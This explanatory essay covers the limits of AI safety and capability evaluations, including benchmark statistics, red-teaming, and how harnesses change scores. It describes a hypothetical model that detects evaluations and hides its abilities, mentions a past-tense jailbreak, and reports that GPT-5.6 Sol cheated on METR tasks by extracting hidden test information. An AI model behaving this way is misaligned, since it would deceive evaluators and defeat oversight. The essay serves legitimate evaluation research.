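# What AI Test Results Can Show: Evidence from Benchmarks, Red-Teaming and Proof

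## What a test result says about an AI system, and what is inferred from it

An evaluation puts an AI system in chosen conditions and scores what it does. Companies evaluate their language models before release, and government institutes and academics run their own evaluations. The results inform decisions about who may use a model and with what safeguards. Deployment is the use of a system for real work, inside or outside the company that built it. Test conditions never exactly match those of deployment, so anyone who relies on a result has to judge how much of it applies in deployment.

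Take a simple case. A company writes 400 requests that its model ought to turn down (help with a burglary, help with a poisoning), puts them to the model and gets 400 refusals. It then announces that the model is safe. In full, the result is something like this:

> The March version of the model was run on these 400 English prompts in a plain chat window, with no tools and one attempt at each. A grading program labelled every reply a refusal.

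Nearly every phrase in that sentence states a condition of the test, and "the model is safe" leaves them all out. The chat window is a minimal harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a budget during a task. A customer may give the same model a web browser and a day to work. The grading program applies a scoring rule, which determines which outcomes count as success or failure. A crude rule that looks for the words "I can't help" will pass a reply that opens with those words and then helps. The date matters too, because companies alter their models after release and users keep finding new ways to ask. The company may have reported its result honestly, but the result does not justify announcing that the model is safe.

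### Linking assumptions

A linking assumption is a premise that connects test conditions to deployment and that the test does not itself supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the structure in symbols:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A stands for additional assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. The inference follows from the measurement and the assumptions together, but usually not from the measurement alone. They describe five kinds of inference from a score and give conditions that would be enough to justify each. Four of these kinds apply to the 400 refusals as follows.

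| Inference | What the company would conclude | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would refuse about as reliably on further prompts from the same source | The prompts played no part in building the model; they are independent samples from one source; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would do so on other prompt sets too | Refusal stays stable across other kinds of prompt and other ways of scoring |
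| Conceptualization | It is harmless | The prompts and the scoring rule capture what harmlessness is |
| Decision | The company should release it | The rule for acting on scores reflects the real costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no bad wider effects |

Each row's conditions add to those of the rows above it. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, an image they take from work on educational testing. If one step fails, the conclusion can fail even though the other steps hold. The 400 refusals are mostly evidence about the first row. The announcement belongs to the third row and the release to the fourth.

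### Construct validity and external validity

The 400 prompts form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a fixed scoring method. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares a benchmark to a school exam, in which a student can get top marks without understanding the subject. This is a concern about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

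In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks, and split each one into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The task may not represent the phenomenon well, and the metric may not measure how well a model does the task. Bean and colleagues point to benchmarks that reuse questions from a school competition without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle large numbers. In ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, an answer counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses. As Freiesleben and Zezulka observe, a model could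 therefore pass on a picture of a miniature schnauzer by guessing that breed along with a tiger and a shovel, and fail by naming two other kinds of schnauzer but not the right one.

With safety, the difficulty starts earlier, in defining what is to be measured. Among the benchmark articles that defined what they measured, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, citing "harmlessness" as an example. A model that refused every request, including a nurse's question about a dose, would also score 400 out of 400. In the most dangerous areas, evaluators cannot measure the phenomenon directly. No test of help with biological weapons ends in an attack, so CSET explains that evaluators use stand-ins, such as whether the model gives accurate information or shortens the time it takes to write a plan.

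External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. A test can measure the right property and still lack external validity. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

ImageNet also shows that a small change in conditions can alter a test result. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt it, following the original method of collecting photographs as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, which the researchers attributed to subtle differences in collection, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. The original results therefore predicted which models would do better on the new pictures, but not their error rates. Safety claims are mostly about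 absolute performance, since a model can refuse harmful requests more often than another and still not refuse often enough.

### Existence claims and absence claims

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. Suppose a team member recasts the burglary request as a scene in a novel and gets full instructions, then gets them again in a fresh session. This establishes an existence claim, that the system gives such instructions in at least one condition. One reproduced failure is enough, and the 400 earlier refusals do not count against it. Repeating the test guards against a corrupted log or a mislabelled reply. The failure does not show how often ordinary users would encounter it, or whether the instructions are any better than what a burglar could find in a library.

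An absence claim states that a system does not show a given behavior in any condition that matters. No finite number of trials without the behavior can establish this, because untested conditions always outnumber tested ones. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^50 different prompts of ten fragments each, and real prompts run to thousands of fragments. If no trial produces the behavior, statistics can place an upper bound on the failure rate for prompts drawn in the same way, which is a useful but weaker claim. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, but only for systems simple enough to permit one.

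Red-teaming has the same limit when it finds nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. Red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have little access to the system or few resources. What they find also depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

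The evidence a claim needs depends on its scope. Test results do not always divide into good marks that support existence claims and clean records that support absence claims. A correct answer to one chemistry question establishes that the model can answer that question. "The model is competent in chemistry" also covers thousands of questions the model was never asked, so it needs a linking assumption as much as "the model is safe" does.

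### Two imaginary models

Two thought experiments show how little a test's outputs can establish by themselves. Neither is meant to describe a real product.

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model has dangerous knowledge of biology, and the "model" is a look-up table containing only the test questions and an expert answer to each. It passes every item but returns nothing when asked any other question. The evaluators mark its answers accurately, but wrongly conclude from the result that the system has a dangerous general ability.

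A model could also have real expertise and an extra component that detects whether an input belongs to the evaluation. The component would send evaluation inputs to a harmless sub-model and all other inputs to the rest of the system, which answers with full skill. The evaluators would see only the sub-model's answers, so they would find no dangerous ability and underestimate what the model can do.

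Analysing a system's answers cannot rule out that it is a look-up table, or a model with a component that operates only during evaluation. For any finite list of inputs and outputs, someone can specify a system of either kind that reproduces it exactly. Adding questions only lengthens the table, or the list of questions the component must detect. The record is exactly as probable if one of these systems produced it as if an ordinary model did, so the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under its rival, equals one.

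Knowing how the test was made can rule out the look-up table. If evaluators write new questions after the company has finalised the model, and keep them secret until the test, the table would need to hold answers to questions that did not yet exist. In a milder and fairly common form of this problem, a model trains on published test questions and memorises some of the answers. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers neither track nor disclose this. Fresh questions are much less useful for ruling out the other machine, because its component might respond to the general style of a test rather than its particular wording. To exclude that machine, evaluators need grounds for believing that the model cannot tell a test from real use, or that it behaves the same way even if it can. That is a substantial assumption, because some real models do recognise tests.

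Srivastava formalises this second case with a model that behaves badly only on certain inputs, which are rare in the test and common in deployment. On all other inputs, it is indistinguishable from a safe model. If the expected number of bad inputs in the test is small, no method of estimating deployment risk from randomly drawn test inputs can be reliable for all such models. For instance, if one test input in 10,000 sets off the behaviour and the evaluators draw 1,000, they have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The theorem is weaker for evaluators who choose their inputs as they go. The minimum error it proves is much smaller, and the wide gap between test and deployment returns only if deployment contains something like a secret key that the evaluators lack. Evaluators who can examine the inside of the model may do better still. These are worst-case results from a single-author preprint,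 and they concern all conceivable models. Whether ordinary training produces models of this kind is an empirical question.

### Hume's problem and severe tests

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that no amount of past experience entails anything about cases not yet observed. Bread has always nourished people, but there is no contradiction in supposing that tomorrow's loaf will not. The past success of such inferences cannot justify them, because expecting that success to continue is itself an inference from past cases to future ones. By the same reasoning, a system's refusal of 400 prompts does not entail that it will refuse the 401st.

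Hume's argument does not make the 400 refusals worthless. It applies equally to drug trials and load tests on bridges, so it gives no special reason to distrust tests of AI. It also gives no reason to believe in the look-up table, since it undercuts that conclusion like any other. It does establish that some assumption of regularity has to come from outside the data. People can state and debate that assumption, and once they grant one, evidence can separate hypotheses sharply. A model that complied with half of all such requests, independently each time, would have less than one chance in 10^120 of refusing 400 in a row. But a model that complies only when the request is presented as fiction would have refused all 400 if none of them was fiction.

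The idea of a severe test captures that difference. A test is severe if it would probably have exposed the flaw if the flaw were there. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), who takes the term from Karl Popper, sets two requirements for data to warrant a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and there must be a high probability that the hypothesis would not have passed the test so well if it were false. In the slides for a seminar talk, Mayo (2024) applied the same rule to claims of any kind, saying that there is no evidence for a claim if people have done little or nothing that would have found any flaws in it.

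Mayo gives the example of a single white swan. It refutes "all swans are black", so it strongly favours "90% of swans are white" over that one rival. But it barely tests the 90% figure, because the true share could just as well be 30%. Similarly, the 400 refusals refute the claim that the model will help with anything, but they barely test the claim that it will help with some rewordings. One way to find out how severe a test is would be to run it on a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. If that model also passes, then passing is very weak evidence that a model lacks the flaw.

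Many Bayesian statisticians don't count severity when weighing evidence, because they hold that once the data are in, only the likelihoods of the competing hypotheses matter. Mayo objects that this ignores how the result was selected. Suppose the company had tried ten sets of prompts and published only the one without failures. That procedure would quite often produce a clean set even from a flawed model, so Mayo would consider the clean set poor evidence. A Bayesian would presumably want to see the other nine sets too, as further data, so the two views have much the same practical implications for a reader of the company's announcement. Severity doesn't solve Hume's problem, though, because the judgement that a test would probably have caught a flaw is itself empirical and relies on its own linking assumptions. The benefit of using severity is that testers have to name the flaw they were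 looking for.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that a system's performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. Tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, partly because they are out of date, cover a narrow range of tasks or contain questions on which the model trained. They may also miss dangerous abilities.

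Many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to measure. On multiple-choice questions, for instance, a model can often reach the right option by a shortcut, which inflates its score. This problem is called poor construct validity, and better test design can reduce it.

Benchmark performance alone also does not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study, language models given further training to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts, so the benchmarks missed the difference. Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Adding more benchmark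 questions of the same kind would not have revealed either problem; researchers had to test different behaviour or examine actual use.

The remaining limit is that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every way a system may fail. For example, researchers found that they could get past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it. A company whose 400 prompts were all in the present tense would not have found this weakness.

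## A safety benchmark with no failures: what zero in 520 shows

AdvBench is one of the best-known sets of harmful instructions for testing whether language models refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to study attacks on models. A model fails an item if it makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction. Zou, Wang and colleagues report 500 instructions, but Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts 520.

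It would not be remarkable for a model to refuse all 520 requests, since Zou and colleagues noted that most models with safety training already refused such requests when asked directly. Three generous assumptions make it easier to work out what this result shows about the model's failure rate: the prompts are independent random draws from the kind of request that matters, each prompt gets one answer, and the grading program makes no mistakes.

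### The rule of three

Let p be the failure rate, the chance that the model complies with a prompt from this source. The model refuses one prompt with probability 1 − p and all 520 with probability (1 − p)^520. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, and at some value of p its probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^520 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures in 520. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.57%, because calculating that probability also requires an assumption, made before the test, about which rates were plausible.

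The bound is roughly 3/n for n trials without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a medical journal in 1983 under the title "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" It gives 0.58% for 520 prompts and 0.75% for the imaginary company's 400 refusals. At 0.58%, a service that received a million such requests could comply with more than 5,700 of them without contradicting the test result.

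Medical reviewers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For a benchmark, the equivalent check is how well the grading detects failures. If the grading program has only a 50% chance of catching each failure, the upper bound doubles to about 1.15%.

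The bound also applies to the whole mixture of prompts, not to each subject within it. If 20 of the 520 prompts concerned weapons, zero failures on those 20 would only bound the failure rate on weapons requests at 14%.

### How often a flawed model would pass

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a given true failure rate would get through AdvBench without a failure, which Kaur calls the probability of false certification. For a model that fails 1 time in 100, it is 0.5%. At 1 in 1,000 it is 59.4%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 94.9%. To keep it below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

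To work out how far a clean record should change someone's mind, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model fails at rate p. Under its rival, the model fails at half that rate, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio for n clean trials is then

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n

and values above 1 favour the lower rate. Take p as 1 in 1,000. A model with this failure rate passes AdvBench 59.4% of the time, and a model with half the rate passes 77.1% of the time. The ratio is about 1.3, so someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the lower rate a probability of about 56%. When the choice is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean record should move that person from 50% to 93%.

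Setting the ratio equal to 10 and solving for n gives the number of clean trials that would shift the odds tenfold:

n = ln 10 / ln[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)] ≈ 4.6/p

| Higher failure rate, p | Chance that a model with rate p passes all 520 | Likelihood ratio in favour of half that rate | Clean trials for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
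| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |

Kaur concludes that a benchmark result with no failures is strong evidence about common harms and almost none about rare ones. This is partly a defence of benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. Whether a tenfold shift is enough for a particular decision depends on the consequences of getting it wrong. Kaur assumes that nobody can afford more than 100,000 prompts, and within that limit no fixed benchmark can provide even a twofold shift once the failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, she would look to other evidence, such as red-teaming that adapts to the model.

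Her paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. She describes the mathematics as elementary, and a calculator is enough to check the table. She assumed the failure rates in it and did not measure how often any model fails. The number of trials needed also depends on the rival hypothesis. If the rival is a model that never fails, a clean record is stronger evidence, and a tenfold shift takes about half as many trials: 230 at a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 23,025 at 1 in 10,000. AdvBench would still be far too small to provide much evidence about the rarer failure.

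Kaur calculates that, at a failure rate p of 1 in 100, a record with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a record with one, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This is easy to misread, because both results are evidence of safety at that rate. A model with that rate would average about five failures in 520 prompts, so even a record with one failure favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1. A single failure counts against the model only when p is below about 1 in 375, and it is stronger evidence than a record with no failures only when p is below about 1 in 750. These comparisons concern failure rates, so they do not affect the claim that the model can fail, which one reproduced failure supports.

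In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) study the related problem of showing that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less often than a chosen threshold. They applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several well-known negative findings rested on too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. Evaluators can reduce the number of trials by checking the evidence after each one and stopping as soon as it is sufficient. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. A 40% reduction from 46,049 trials would still leave more than 27,000.

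Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than putting a bound on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. In *Claude 2*, its announcement of a model released in 2023, Anthropic said the model was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than its predecessor on an internal set of harmful prompts. It did not give the number of prompts or failures alongside the claim, so readers could not tell whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

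### What counts as one trial

So far each prompt has counted as a separate piece of evidence. But benchmark designers often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one request for a bomb recipe will probably refuse the same request in slightly different words. In the extreme case, the model treats every wording of a request alike. If the 520 prompts are 52 requests in ten wordings each, the evaluator then has only 52 trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to 5.6%.

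Between this extreme and full independence, survey statisticians use a correction called the design effect:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each family of similar prompts, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results within a family. A correlation of 0 means the results are unrelated, and 1 means they are always the same. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the equivalent is about 153. Kaur gives these family sizes and correlations as illustrations, not as measurements of AdvBench.

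She also warns that the correction is only a rough guide when an evaluator wants a bound on failures. Applying the rule of three to 274 prompts gives 1.1%. She prefers to model the dependence directly with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each family has its own failure rate. For 52 families of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1, this model gives an upper bound of about 0.8%. Both bounds are looser than the one for independent prompts.

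The unit of counting also matters when evaluators collect several answers to each prompt. Kaur takes an example from the model card for Claude 2, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts held out from training and found four cases in which a response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four in 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But this is a rate per prompt, and the evaluators had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Anthropic did not report how many of those answers were bad. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever any of its five answers was bad, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 bad answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

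A user who asks once gets one answer, so the rate per answer is the better guide to ordinary use. The rate per prompt is closer to what an attacker who tries the same request five times would see. Dividing four bad prompts by 1,640 answers would give neither rate. A company with a clean record could make a similar mistake by sampling five answers to each AdvBench prompt and claiming 2,600 trials, which would lower the upper bound to 0.12%. The extra answers would show more about the model's behaviour on those 520 prompts, but they wouldn't test it on new prompts.

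AI companies rarely publish such details. In a preliminary review of nine documents that companies published between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one rate of harmful output reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to correct for the similarity between trials.

### From test prompts to real requests

Even with 520 independent prompts, the bound of 0.57% applies only to requests from the same source. To extend it to deployment, an evaluator needs an assumption about how the mix of harmful requests a model receives in use differs from the mix in AdvBench. The comparison is limited to harmful requests because AdvBench contains no ordinary ones.

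Divide all harmful requests into kinds. Let q(x) be the share of kind x among test prompts, d(x) its share among harmful requests in deployment, and h(x) the rate at which the model fails on it. Then

failure rate in the test = Σ q(x)h(x)

failure rate in deployment = Σ d(x)h(x)

Suppose no kind of request is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test. Then d(x) is at most c × q(x) for every kind, so every term in the deployment sum is at most c times the matching term in the test sum. It follows that

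failure rate in deployment ≤ c × failure rate in the test

and the upper bound grows by the same factor. With c = 20, the bound of 0.57% becomes 11.5%, or about one harmful request in nine.

A model could come close to that limit. For example, it might comply with every harmful request in the past tense and refuse all others. Suppose past-tense requests make up 0.5% of the source the test prompts are drawn from and 10% of harmful requests in use. The model would then have about a 7% chance of refusing all 520 prompts, even though in use it would comply with one harmful request in ten.

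For a kind of request that could never have appeared in the test, q(x) is zero and no value of c is large enough. Without further assumptions, the evaluator must allow that the model could fail on every such request. If these requests make up a share u of harmful requests in deployment, and c = 20 covers the rest, the upper bound is u + 11.5%, or 21.5% when u is 10%. A bigger benchmark from the same source would reduce the 11.5% but not u. AdvBench consists of short instructions in English, so zero failures on it give no bound for requests in code or in other languages, or for instructions hidden in a document that the model opens with a tool.

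The derivation also assumes that the model fails on a given kind of request equally often in testing and in deployment. That can be false if the model has different tools in deployment or recognises the test.

To find out how different benchmark prompts are from real ones, Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, where higher scores mean more similar text, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but only about 0.06 against user queries. These scores don't provide a value for c, which depends on how often each kind of request occurs. They also don't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, because most people in the collection were using the chatbots normally. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to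 compare the benchmarks with.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers had already faced the problem of proving that failures are rare, with far stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years to see a single failure.

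Developers had hoped to avoid such long tests by recording how the failure rate fell as they fixed bugs and extending the trend. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

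Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, if a company puts a filter in front of its model, and each on its own lets through one harmful request in 1,000, the two together let through one in a million only if requests that get past the filter are no more likely than others to get past the model.

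Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a period without failures should lead someone to expect. They began with an observer who considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the probability of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

which is one half when t equals t₀. On the same starting assumption, a model that has refused 520 prompts has about an even chance of refusing the next 520 from the same source.

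Few engineers start out so ignorant, as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge. They therefore consider an observer with some confidence in how the software was built, who sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of running for a million. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test contributed very little. They also insist that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and say that nobody knew how to use a system's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

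A chatbot's developers may not need a one-in-a-billion failure rate, and they can send a model 46,049 prompts much faster than testers can run an aircraft system for a century. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short article looking back on the original, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test software and the method for judging outputs then matter more than the number of trials. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, which some later writers had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

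### Forecasting failures from near misses

A count of failures doesn't measure how close the model came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on the first try may get a harmful answer on the fiftieth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used this randomness to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in a test.

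For each prompt, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten prompts with the highest scores. They fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. They then extend the line to a share of one in 90,000 to forecast the score of the worst prompt among 90,000. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a line of this kind for many distributions, though not all.

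To test the method on misuse, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some of the rest must have been off by far more, although most of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors averaged less than 0.02. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

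Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence of instructions, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and counted any that contained a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also found that the overall risk could be high even when no single prompt worked often. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

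This method partly answers Butler and Finelli's pessimism of 1993. It gets more information from each prompt than a pass or a fail, and the researchers checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries. But they extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas the 1993 example required about eleven, and the results depended heavily on the choice of curve. When they forecast what share of prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability, their own method was off by a factor of six or seven on average. A more conventional curve, the log-normal, was off by a factor of between 2,000 and 10,000. Nobody has yet checked which curve is right for the billions of queries that a popular model receives, because generating that many test queries would cost too much.

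Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Forecasts from 900 requests therefore apply to a much larger number of similar requests, but not to new kinds that attackers might invent after release.

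## Capability scores that change with the test set-up: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and SWE-bench

A refusal benchmark like AdvBench grades a model's reply to a single prompt. Many capability tests use agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. An agent's score depends on the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), how long the agent may work, and how graders treat correct answers reached by forbidden methods. In 2026, such choices moved one model's score from 63% to nearly 100%, and another's from 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

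### The 50% time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete and publishes the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the time a human expert takes to complete it, though the model usually works several times faster. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success.

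METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and researchers estimate the length of the rest. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes.

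No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the long end of the curve. In an analysis of its own method, METR (2026) recalculated the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, counting every failure on a task under 15 minutes as a success. The horizon fell to 9 hours, because a few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so that the predicted success rate reached 50% at a longer task length. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell to about 7 hours, almost entirely because this removed a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well.

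### Three ways to score a cheat

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. It defines cheating to include exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

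METR normally marks these attempts as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also calculated the horizon with them left out and with them counted as successes.

| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What this treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done about as well as in its honest attempts at similar tasks |
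| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Any route to the answer counts as ability |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the testers leave them out, and 70% if they count as successes. Curves through those points with β at 0.6 give horizons of about 4, 16 and 66 hours.

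The attempts don't show which assumption is right, because a model that takes a shortcut gives no evidence about whether it could have done the work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out the two larger figures. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it also had no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval for that estimate runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour figure is correct only if METR caught the cheating and the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

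METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### One model on two harnesses

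ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players. The benchmark's designers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses in September 2026 and published both sets of results on the same day in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the conversation grows long, this harness replaces the older material with a summary (compaction).

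| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores that drew attention, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the gap between the two harnesses is 36 points. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level.

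ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what Astra can do inside OpenAI's own products, because those products also retain reasoning and use compaction. The Standard score is probably the better guide for someone who plans to run several companies' models in one simple program. Neither score shows how Astra would perform on open-ended work, since the games have fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

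OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI sells access to the interface it recommends in the article, so it had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a larger gain.

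### Why a low score is a lower bound

The effort that testers make to get a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. If s(c) is the model's score with set-up c, its ability in this sense is the highest value of s(c) over every possible set-up:

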